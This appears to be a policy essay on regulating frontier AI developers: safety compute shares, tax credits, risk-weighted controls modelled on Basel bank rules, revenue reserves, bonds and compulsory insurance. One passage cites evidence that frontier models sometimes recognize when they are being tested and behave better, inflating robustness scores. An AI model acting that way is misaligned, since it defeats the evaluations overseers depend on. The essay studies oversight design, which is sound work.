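Training a model to follow instructions is safety work, since a model that ignores them is dangerous, but customers also pay for it. The same is true of fixing a model that alters customers' files, or of testing whether a model gives reliable answers. Arbel mentions studies in which scores on safety tests rose along with models' general abilities, so ordinary progress could be mistaken for progress on safety.

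This makes a required share easy to meet on paper. Consider a developer that uses 500 units of computing power for research:

| Work | Units | Counted as safety before the law | Counted as safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Training models to follow instructions | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Testing reliability | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Making models more capable | 350 | 0 | 0 |
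| Safety share of research | | 6% | 30% |

If the law requires 25%, or 125 units, the developer now complies with 25 units to spare, although it hasn't reallocated any computing power and none of its labels is clearly false.

A developer can also change the total used to calculate the share. If it describes 200 of the 350 units as product development, research shrinks to 300 units and the original 30 become 10% of it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is about measuring how much a model cost to make, but one of its rules would help here. It recommends counting all the computing power that went into a system, including everything upstream of the final version. It also suggests that regulators may want to regulate developers or families of models, because separate models may differ only by a small amount of extra training.

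Regulators would also need to look at the whole company because chips taken from one model can move to others. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI moved the model into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's staff moved the chips because they were valuable and had other uses, not to evade anything, and they would do the same if a safety share applied to only one model or one data center.

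To keep developers from relabeling other work as safety work, a regulator could define safety work narrowly, excluding anything customers would pay for. That would exclude some of the most useful work, such as training models not to deceive their users. The regulator could instead accept that safety work improves capabilities and try to measure by how much. As an alternative to publishing safety findings, the AI Futures Project suggests having auditors estimate what a developer would gain by using its findings in its best models, and setting the required minimum accordingly.

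Gan's results suggest that this estimate would be worth making. Gan tested 13 versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works, and calculated how much worse a constant split would do if the regulator had to choose it without knowing which version was true. In the ten versions where safety work did not advance capabilities, the loss was at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk, but it reached 5.9 points in the other three. A regulator that underestimates how much safety work advances capabilities requires too little of it, because it overestimates how much customers lose from that work.

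### When the minimum binds only one company

Companies that build products on a developer's model respond to rules, as its competitors do. Many people use frontier models through these products, such as software that summarizes doctors' notes, and the safety of each product depends on both the developer and the company that makes it. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari studied this relationship in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their mathematical model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company adapts it for a particular market. Each decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

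Laufer describes the main result in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* A minimum that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe than no rule at all if it is no higher than the level the companies would have reached by themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Without a rule, the developer contributes 6 points of safety and the second company 4, for a total of 10. The developer contributes that much because the second company would not make up for a worse model, and the product would sell badly. Now suppose the law requires the second company to deliver a product with at least 9 points. The developer can cut its contribution to 2, because the second company must supply the other 7. The second company contributes 3 points more than before and the developer 4 fewer, so the product complies with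 the law but has 9 points instead of 10.

In the same model, well-chosen minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect, because each can invest knowing that the other must also contribute. In some cases, the product becomes safer and performs better, and both companies earn more.

A safety share for frontier developers would bind the company that builds the model, so it is not the case Laufer warns about. But a hospital software company that uses the model might still reasonably treat the legal safety share as a reason to test less, even though the developer spent the money on controlling future models and knows nothing about doctors' notes. The result comes from a theoretical model, and Laufer says it does not measure the effect of any existing law.

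### A tax credit instead

Governments could pay for part of the safety work instead of requiring it. ARI proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI safety and security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings apart from sensitive details, and keep a public scaling policy. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Arbel, who has designed a similar credit with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal, cites as a precedent the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed how they spent additional money. Arbel thinks a credit could do the same for rich AI developers, and that Congress is much more likely to pass one than a mandate.

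The size of the incentive depends on which spending the credit covers. If it covers only the increase over the previous year, a company that raises its annual safety spending by $100 million and keeps it there receives $25 million once, which is 2.5% of the extra $1 billion it spends over ten years. If the credit covers all qualifying spending, companies have a better reason to spend more, but taxpayers also pay for work that was already under way. Either way, a company that does not yet make a profit, such as OpenAI, would get little immediate help unless the government paid the credit in cash.

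Even the full 25% credit may be too little. The research that cost 10 million dollars and saved its developer 4 million would cost 7.5 million after the credit, so the developer would still lose 3.5 million. The developer would need a 60% credit to break even. A mandate does not have to make safety work profitable, and it also makes rivals slow down together.

Relabeling would be a problem under a credit too, and Arbel calls it the most serious objection. He replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputation. That is a good answer to the fear that they would spend the subsidy on capabilities, but a company could claim the credit for instruction training it would do anyway without any elaborate scheme. ARI's eight qualifying fields include data privacy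 and collaboration between people and AI, and most product teams could find something to claim there. Relabeling under a credit wastes public money, whereas under a mandate it lets a developer appear to have done safety research that nobody did.

### Existing law

No law in force appears to require AI developers to devote a set share of computing power or budget to safety work. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the main American state laws on frontier AI and describes their core requirements as largely the same. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but lets them decide how much to spend on safety. The European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency duties for model developers and for companies that build on their models, but doesn't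 set a safety budget for either.

Newer proposals follow the same pattern. ARI (2026) built its blueprint for a federal law around minimum safety standards, independent checks and government access to information about models that developers use internally. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. According to Gan, the accord does not specify an amount of computing power for safety research.

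Enforcing a share would also require records that at least one developer does not keep. In its filing, Anthropic says that it plans and assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Before Congress could require a share of 5% or 25%, it would have to make developers record how they use their computing power.

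## Safety requirements that rise with a model's risk

Under a fixed safety share, a company whose model reads invoices must devote the same percentage to safety as one whose model runs commands on its customers' computers. Bank rules once treated different risks alike too. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, gave company loans a single weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a thriving manufacturer as for an equal loan to a failing shop. Basel II, which German banks adopted in 2007, let a bank replace the single weight with one that rose with the borrower's estimated chance of default.

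To do the same for AI, a regulator would need an amount to replace the loan and a weight for how dangerous the model is. One recent proposal starts from the computing power that went into a model, and another from the revenue it earns.

### Computing power at risk

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes using three measurements to set how tightly a developer must control a model. The measurements are for models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable versions and which few laws cover. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, because neither of the American agencies he would put in charge can require them to report.

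His estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do is its effective compute-at-risk:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into the model, adjusted for better algorithms. Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it matches the most autonomous system built so far, and 1 for reach if it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely used model.

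Mehta works through an invented case, Model X, which a large developer uses as a research assistant. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools, a lasting memory and long tasks to work on, but it cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it. It does, however, write code into an automated system that feeds the developer's products, so its reach is 0.15. The estimate is:

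3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The developer disclosed only part of what the model's tools can do, and an evaluator can say no more than that autonomy lies between 0.55 and 0.85 and reach between 0.10 and 0.25. Mehta's rule takes the top of each range:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

His strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls in it under the cautious estimate but not under the central one. All his thresholds are illustrative, and a pilot would have to replace them. A developer that reveals less gets a higher score, which is a sensible way to discourage secrecy.

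Full disclosure of the tools would not have moved the model out of the top tier, although Mehta blames the result on the partial disclosure. Even if autonomy were known to be exactly 0.70, reach could still be as high as 0.25, which gives a product of 5.25 × 10²⁵. If the developer instead proved that reach was 0.15 and left autonomy uncertain, the product would be 3.8 × 10²⁵ and the model would leave the top tier. The most valuable disclosure for this model is therefore where its code ends up.

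A very capable model in a sealed test environment has a reach close to zero. Multiplying by that reach makes its score close to zero too, even though somebody could connect the model to other systems in an afternoon. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for the reach of any highly capable model and would rescore a model whenever its reach changed.

### Hours of testing and steadiness under pressure

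The other two measurements concern how well people understand the model. Mehta counts the hours experts have spent red-teaming it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. He gives less weight to hours from testers who depend on the developer or have limited access to the model.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, with full access to the model's internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
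| Outside contractor, able to retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute, able only to send it many requests | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the top tier needs 1,000 weighted hours. The developer's own team alone worked 1,200 hours on Model X, but after the discounts the model has only a little over half the weighted hours it needs.

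The last measurement, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint across a standing set of hostile prompts and long tasks. Model X reliably refuses ordinary hostile prompts but does worse on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. It scores 0.62, and the top tier requires 0.75.

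Because Model X failed both tests, it may send data only to destinations on an approved list, and it may not write to the automated code system until an independent auditor has examined that connection. The developer may not give it more users or tools. Independent evaluators must also test it before anyone reconsiders its tier, and this testing adds to its weighted hours.

Mehta calls these requirements buffers, but they work more like a minimum requirement that gets stricter as the score rises. A developer cannot draw on them when something goes wrong, as a bank draws on its buffer. They do make correction easier, because once Model X no longer writes code for customers' products, the developer can shut it down without breaking those products.

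### Tighter rules during a surge

Mehta would also tighten the requirements whenever the whole industry sped up. His trigger, the Capability Surge Index, measures the recent rate of change in the combined compute-at-risk of the leading developers' models. Two faster signals supplement it: models crossing thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the slope of scores on standard tests of autonomous work. He is concerned with periods of weeks to a few quarters, far shorter than the credit cycles that bank regulators watch. Officials could depart from the index, but they would have to justify their decision publicly in relation to it, as bank regulators do with a measure of credit relative to national income.

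The requirements would relax when progress slowed. Mehta thinks a scheme that visibly loosens is more likely to survive a change of government than one that only tightens.

Regulators relax the countercyclical buffer so that banks can absorb losses. Safety requirements that loosen when AI progress slows would work differently, because a slow quarter has little to do with whether a model has just misbehaved. A developer that found a serious fault during a surge in progress would face its strictest requirements just when it needed engineers for the repair. A ban on new users would hardly affect the repair, but compulsory audits might, because they take up the same engineers' time.

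The last part of the scheme applies to whole companies. Mehta would designate some developers as Systemically Important AI Institutions based on their capabilities, their share of computing power and how many other products depend on them. Each company's requirements would rise with its total footprint, regardless of any one model's score, much as the surcharge on the largest banks does.

### A reserve set by revenue

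Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposes that developers hold a reserve equal to a share of their token revenue. This is the money customers pay to use a model, usually charged by the token, a short piece of text. The share depends on how well anyone can verify what the model does. In the earlier example, the developer's best-selling model earns 10 million dollars a day, or 3.65 billion dollars a year. The last column shows how long the reserve could replace the lost sales if the developer withdrew that model.

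| Kind of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue | Reserve on $3.65 billion | Days of sales it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with mathematical proofs covering more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% | $37–110 million | 4–11 |
| General, having passed standard tests and outside red-teaming | 5–10% | $183–365 million | 18–37 |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $730 million–$1.28 billion | 73–128 |

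The best-selling model that sometimes alters customers' files probably belongs in the last row of the table. Even the lowest reserve in that row would be twelve times the 60 million dollars of sales lost during the model's repair.

It is unclear whether the developer could spend the money this way, because Chatwell doesn't say what would release it. When a reader objected that banks hold capital against financial losses while people worry about AI for other reasons, Chatwell agreed that the other harms matter more. But he defended the reserve, saying that money is something policymakers can control and is "probably the only stick they have to hand". On this reading, the reserve is meant to make risky models less profitable.

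The reserve requirement is a fairly weak penalty. If investors expect a return of 12% and the reserve earns 4% in government bonds, holding 730 million dollars costs the developer about 58 million a year. Moving the model to the middle row, at 10%, would halve that cost, saving the developer 29 million dollars a year, or 0.8% of the model's revenue. That might pay for a good deal of outside testing, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone to withdraw a profitable model.

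The reserve would cost even less if the developer could spend it, as a bank can spend its capital. The 81 billion dollars that Anthropic raised in its share sale would by itself satisfy a 35% requirement until its token revenue passed about 230 billion dollars a year, provided that losses had not used up the money. The requirement would therefore have an effect only if the developer had to keep the reserve in cash or safe assets, separate from its other money. A regulator could then let the developer draw on the reserve to replace sales lost through a correction, and make it refill the reserve from later earnings before paying dividends. This would work like a bank's capital buffer, and Chatwell's percentages are a plausible guide to its size.

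Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. Model X earns nothing because only the developer's own researchers use it, so its reserve would be zero. If a developer halved its prices and customers used the model as much as before, the developer's reserve would halve too. Mehta's formula works better for models used only inside the company.

Chatwell also suggests putting the charge on businesses that use AI, in proportion to the risk of the models they choose. In Laufer's model, a rule that applied only to these businesses could let the developer do less about safety. A charge that decreased whenever the developer made its AI safer would avoid that problem, because customers would be willing to pay more for a safer one.

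### Scores that fall when a rival advances

Mehta's formula measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems, so the scale moves with the industry. He considers this an advantage, but it also makes a model's score depend partly on what other companies do. If a rival builds a system 30% more autonomous than any before it, the top of Model X's range falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and its compute-at-risk falls to 4.9 × 10²⁵. Model X then drops out of the strictest tier, even though it hasn't changed and is no less able to damage the developer's products.

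The surge index has the same problem. Take two developers whose models each took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and have the maximum reach. One model scores 1 for autonomy and the other 0.8, so their combined compute-at-risk is 5.4 × 10²⁶. If the leader doubles its model's autonomy, that model still scores 1, because 1 is the maximum. The other model's score falls to 0.4, and the combined figure drops to 4.2 × 10²⁶. The main part of the index would fall by 22% during the kind of surge it is meant to detect. Only the dangerous-capability thresholds and test scores that supplement it would indicate an increase.

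The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. It defines high-impact capabilities, one of the marks of a model with systemic risk, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that, read literally, this would count any leading model as a systemic risk even if its safeguards were nearly perfect, and argues that the law must therefore also require evidence of the risk itself. A relative definition can also cover too few models, because an older model can stop counting as advanced while keeping all its abilities.

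Relative scores help a regulator decide which developers lead the industry, and so which belong in the systemically important tier. To judge how much harm a model could do, the regulator would do better to fix the scale to a named system from a particular year and let later models score above 1. Model X would then keep its score until its developer modified the model. The regulator would have to update the scale occasionally, but it would decide when, and rivals' product launches wouldn't change the rules unnoticed.

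### What an hour of testing shows

Model X is 412 weighted hours short of its target. Its developer could close the gap with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, which is less than nine weeks' work for four people. Fully independent testers with full access would need only 412 hours, because their hours are not discounted. A company that already employs red-teamers may still find it easier to use its own team.

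Either way, the total number of weighted testing hours measures only how hard people looked for flaws. Suppose two models have 1,000 weighted hours each, and in the last 200 hours testers found a dozen new serious flaws in the first and none in the second. Both get the same score, though the first is plainly not ready. Finding a flaw even raises a model's score slightly, because the hours spent on it count.

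Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model is not always safer, but defends measuring testing hours because an untested model is certainly more uncertain. He is right, and this justifies using hours as a minimum for entry. He also wants to discount hours that repeat what other testers have already tried. A regulator could go further by counting the new serious flaws found in the most recent block of testing and keeping a model in the stricter tier until that number falls close to zero.

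The robustness score measures results, which partly makes up for this. But developers will know what kinds of tasks the standing tests contain and can train for them. Mehta also cites evidence that frontier models sometimes recognize when they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it notices would get an inflated score.

### How banks lowered their own risk weights

Banks have had nearly twenty years to find the weak points of requirements based on measured risk. Under Basel II, banks estimated defaults with their own statistical models. Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model for its own lending decisions for at least three years.

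In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) studied what followed in Germany. Of 1,603 banks, the 45 that adopted the new approach made about half of the loans. These banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, so for several years each had some loans under its own models and others under the old fixed weights. Each bank estimated the chance of default for both groups, but the estimate affected its capital requirement only for the first. The figures below cover loans to companies from 2008 to 2012.

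| | Loans under the bank's own models | Loans under fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

At a total capital requirement of 8%, a bank needed 3.9 million euros of capital for 100 million euros of loans in the first group and 4.9 million in the second. Yet borrowers in the first group defaulted more often. The interest rates suggest that the banks knew, since they charged those borrowers more while telling the supervisor that they were safer. (The researchers had to work out interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the loans.)

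Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of companies, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank's estimate affected its capital and the other's did not. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 45% lower, and the risk weights were 10% to 15% lower.

Banks understated risk mostly for safer borrowers, where doing so lowered their capital requirements the most. Under the Basel formula, cutting an estimated default probability from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, while cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers it by only about 8. When the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs, average risk weights were lower in most years and losses were higher. In the 2021 version of the study, Behn and colleagues add that banks with more to gain from underreporting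 did more of it.

The evidence from Behn and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, covers one country over five years that began with a financial crisis. Nobody observed bankers deliberately understating risk, but there is no reason to expect honest errors to be largest where they save the most capital.

### The 72.5% floor

The Basel Committee responded with the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its modeled requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of the requirement under the standard weights. The bank described earlier has 60 of capital and risk-weighted assets of 600 under the standard weights. If its own models give risk-weighted assets of 400, its capital ratio would be 15% without the floor. The floor raises those assets to 435 (72.5% × 600), which lowers the ratio to 13.8%. If its models give 500, the floor has no effect.

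The floor limits how far a bank can understate its risk, but a bank can still understate it by a good margin and stay within the rule. In the German figures, the average weight under banks' own models was about 80% of the average under fixed weights, so a floor of 72.5% would not have affected it. The comparison is rough because the floor applies to a bank's total and regulators have since revised the standard weights. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports a Basel Committee estimate that the floor would affect almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

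Politicians and regulators still disagree over the output floor. The Basel Committee (2025) counted it as in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions, and Britain kept it in final rules due to start in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). In *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, Walker (2025) expected the full floor to raise European Union banks' risk-weighted assets by 8% on average by 2033. EU officials are considering ways to soften it, and Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) finds that making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction in risk-weighted assets by 2033.

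Wilkes (2026) explains in *Europe’s next chore* that the pressure on Europe comes partly from the United States. American regulators proposed in March to leave out the floor, but for credit and operational risk their proposal goes further than the floor does. According to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, a single standard method would replace the largest banks' own models for these risks, and banks would keep their models only for trading risk, where data are plentiful. In *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), the R Street Institute welcomed the package's lower capital requirements and did not expect a final rule before late 2026.

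### A floor for AI scores

Mehta expects developers to game his measurements too and borrows three remedies from banking. With standard tables, any trained evaluator could score a model's autonomy and reach, and the tables would act as the floor. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one. Outside auditors could examine how a developer chose its numbers, and serious misreporting would carry penalties.

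He does not give a percentage for the floor, but the 72.5% used in banking shows how it might work. Suppose Model X's developer scores it at 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, while the standard tables score it at 0.7 and 0.2, which gives 4.2 × 10²⁵. A 72.5% floor would raise the developer's figure to 3.0 × 10²⁵, which is double the original but still more than a quarter below the standard figure.

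Standard tables are the best of the three ideas because they remove most of the developer's discretion, but it is harder to say what numbers should go in them. Behn and colleagues had data on tens of thousands of loans and could see which borrowers stopped paying, so they could show that banks' estimates were too low. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models that misbehaved, sorted by autonomy and reach. A table would therefore contain its writers' best guesses, though every developer would at least be using the same ones. Given the German experience and the American proposal, an AI regulator has little reason to let developers score themselves first and add a floor later.

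Publishing two scores takes little effort and is worth doing, though a gap between them would not show which was wrong. In Germany, the interest rate a bank charged showed what it believed about risk when its own money was at stake. An AI regulator could look for similar evidence in how a developer treats its own model. If a company reports that its model has low autonomy but makes staff approve every command the model runs on the company's systems, an auditor should ask why.

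Mehta's defenses also have a gap. He argues that a developer cannot reduce its requirements by testing less, because few hours and a low robustness score each lead to tighter controls. But the targets of 1,000 hours and 0.75 apply to models in the top tier, and compute-at-risk determines the tier. If lower tiers have easier targets, a developer that persuaded the regulator to accept a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵ for Model X would also face easier targets for hours and robustness. Basing both targets on training compute alone, which is harder to dispute, would largely close the gap.

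### Who gains from complicated rules

After the change, the 45 German banks increased their lending by about 9% compared with the rest. Only large banks could afford the models, and regulators had deliberately set the formula so that using them would reduce capital requirements. The banks whose failure would do the most damage therefore got a reduction that smaller competitors could not.

Something similar could happen in AI even without a discount. Compliance costs of 20 million dollars a year would take about 0.5% of revenue from a developer earning 3.65 billion and 20% from one earning 100 million. Mehta would address this by making the requirements proportional to capability and footprint, and by offering start-ups supervised trial periods, free compliance software and grants for academic and non-profit developers. This should protect a small company with a modest model, but it would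 do less for one that trains a very capable model, because that company would face the top tier without a large company's income. If the model is as dangerous as its rivals, that burden is worth accepting, and grants are a better remedy than a lower standard. The German case is also a more specific warning against offering easier requirements in return for sophisticated measurement that only rich firms can produce.

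Placing a company in the systemically important tier also tells lenders and investors that the government believes its failure would harm everyone. They may conclude that the government will not let it fail, and the company would then receive the subsidy that Admati and Hellwig describe for banks.

The surcharge on the largest banks makes the label expensive, and each of these banks must also write a "living will", a plan for winding it up without a rescue. Mehta proposes a version of this for AI, in which developers plan in advance how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model. Investors probably also know already which companies a government would hesitate to lose, with or without an official list. Governments can change their minds about such lists. Mehta recounts that the American council that designates non-bank financial firms tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal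 in 2026. He would let developers challenge a designation in court, partly because a government could use the label against a company it disliked.

For AI developers, the more worrying kind of support may be leniency from regulators rather than money. Officials who have certified that hospitals and banks depend on a company's model will find it harder to order the model off the market, and the company will know it. A living will that covers only how to switch off the model does little to prevent this. It would also have to name what those customers would use instead, and the developer would have to keep that alternative running before anyone needed it.

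## Bonds and compulsory insurance against harm from AI

A developer that keeps a safer model ready as a replacement may still withdraw a dangerous one too late. The people harmed by the dangerous model would then have to sue, and after a large enough disaster the developer might not have the money to pay them. Governments have long had this problem with mines, oil wells and nuclear power plants. They deal with it by requiring financial assurance, which is proof in advance that there is money for future harm or clean-up. The proof can be a bond, trust fund, guarantee or insurance policy.

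### Who holds the money and who receives it

A bank keeps its capital and uses it in its business. Under financial assurance, a third party holds the money or promises to pay it, so victims do not have to compete with a bankrupt firm's other creditors.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who receives it | What the firm bears after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | The bank, which lends or invests it | Nobody directly; it absorbs the bank's losses | The whole loss, up to its capital |
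| Surety bond | A surety company, which promises to pay if the firm does not | The regulator or the people the firm owes | A debt to the surety company |
| Trust fund | An independent trustee | Whoever does the clean-up | The loss of money it has already paid in |
| Guarantee | A bank or parent company, which promises to pay | The regulator or the people the firm owes | Usually a debt to the guarantor |
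| Liability insurance | An insurer | People the firm has harmed | Any deductible, and perhaps a higher premium |

A solvent firm with a surety bond still bears the full cost of its failures, because the surety company can demand repayment. Insurance transfers the cost to the insurer permanently. This can cause moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

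Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a firm takes too little care even when courts work perfectly, because it treats any harm larger than its assets as equal to them.

Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 1% risk of causing $1,000 million of harm, and could remove the risk by spending $5 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the precaution is worth its price. But the firm can lose only $100 million, so its own expected loss is $1 million and it does not spend the $5 million. If it had $600 million at stake, its expected loss would be $6 million and it would pay for the precaution.

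A regulator could increase what firms stand to lose by refusing to license any firm worth less than $600 million. Of the possible remedies, this is the closest to a capital requirement. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that the rule also excludes small firms whose activity is worth having, such as one that could easily afford the $5 million.

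Compulsory insurance avoids that. The firm worth $100 million could buy $1,000 million of cover for about $10 million a year, the expected harm. It would not choose to, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. Requiring the cover by law makes the firm more careful if the insurer can see whether it has taken the precaution. The premium then falls to almost nothing once it has, so the firm spends $5 million to save $10 million. If the insurer can't see, the premium is the same either way, and the firm is less careful than an uninsured one because it no longer has even its own $100 million to lose.

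Whether compulsory insurance would make AI developers safer depends on what insurers can observe. In Shavell's example of a nuclear utility, an insurer can check at low cost that a safety device is in place but may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators.

### Oil wells and mines

A company that drills for oil on federal land in the United States must plug the well and restore the site when production ends. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases the land, holds a bond in case the company goes bankrupt first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Oil and Gas* (2019) that the average bond in 2018 was $2,122 per well. The bureau has since estimated that cleaning up a well costs $71,000 on average, so the bonds covered about 3% of the cost. GAO judged that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells were probably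 too small. In less than two years, the bureau identified 89 new wells that it would have to clean up itself.

The bureau had not changed its minimum bonds since the 1950s and 1960s. GAO found that the $10,000 minimum for a single lease would have been $66,279 in 2018 had it kept pace with inflation. A $25,000 bond covered all of a company's wells in a state, so a company with ten wells posted $2,500 a well and one with a hundred posted $250. Officials could demand more, but 82% of bonds were at the minimum, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026).

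In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bonds to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state. The statewide bond covers the median company's clean-up cost of $497,000, but only 11% of the average cost of $4.7 million, which is much higher because a few companies have very many wells. In June 2026 the bureau proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against the proposal, says it would expose the public to $6.2 billion in costs, though taxpayers would pay that much only if every operator abandoned its wells.

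Inflation took decades to make the oil bonds inadequate, but a fixed bond for an AI developer would become inadequate much faster. If the harm its models could do doubled every year, a bond that covered all of that harm today would cover only an eighth of the potential harm in three years.

Mining bonds have mostly followed a better rule. GAO found in 2010 that regulations for extracting federally owned resources other than oil and gas generally based bonds on the cost of restoring the land or used more recent minimums than the oil and gas regulations did. American law requires a coal company's bond to be large enough for the regulator to finish the restoration if the company does not. It also lets regulators accept a financially strong company's own promise instead, but that promise loses value if the company fails, which is when the regulator is most likely to need it. Three of the largest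 American coal companies, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, had made such promises when they filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016.

### Nuclear power

Owners of American nuclear plants must show throughout a plant's life that they will have the money to dismantle it. Most pay into trust funds that they can't use for anything else. This arrangement suits a cost that is certain to arise and that engineers can estimate, but an accident may never happen and could cost almost any amount.

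For accidents, Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, which encouraged private investment in nuclear power by limiting what a plant's owner could owe. The current amounts are in NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor:

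$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge on the second amount can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation. In return for this limit, owners must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims have much less to prove.

Reactor owners promise to pay the second layer's $15 billion after an accident, and no fund holds the money in advance. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no accident has exhausted the first layer. The largest set of claims, from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost about $71 million.

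At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors released radiation at once and damage to the public passed $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics call the scheme a subsidy because owners do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims might receive less money, and receive it later, through ordinary lawsuits.

### The cover AI developers have now

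No law in force appears to require frontier developers to insure themselves or post a bond against harm from their models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses a mandate as something lawmakers would still have to introduce.

Developers do buy ordinary business insurance. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most kinds of AI harm seen so far, such as false statements by a chatbot or copyright violations. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers could dispute the claims, and some are adding exclusions. Verisk, a company that supplies insurers with standard policy wording, has written exclusions for generative AI.

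Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single event. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a power grid could trigger all of these restrictions except the nuclear one.

### Compulsory catastrophe insurance

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but says the company did not fund the research, compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. The weaker one would require many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for the business and exclude catastrophes. Google or Microsoft could meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive would have no more reason than its parent to refuse a risky project. The coal regulators had the same problem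 with companies' own promises.

He prefers to require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only against catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions, from an insurer that has a strong credit rating and isn't a captive (one owned by the company it insures). He expects this to encourage the formation of a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Insurers might ask for more than 10% of the sum insured each year, or over $200 million for $2 billion of cover, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%.

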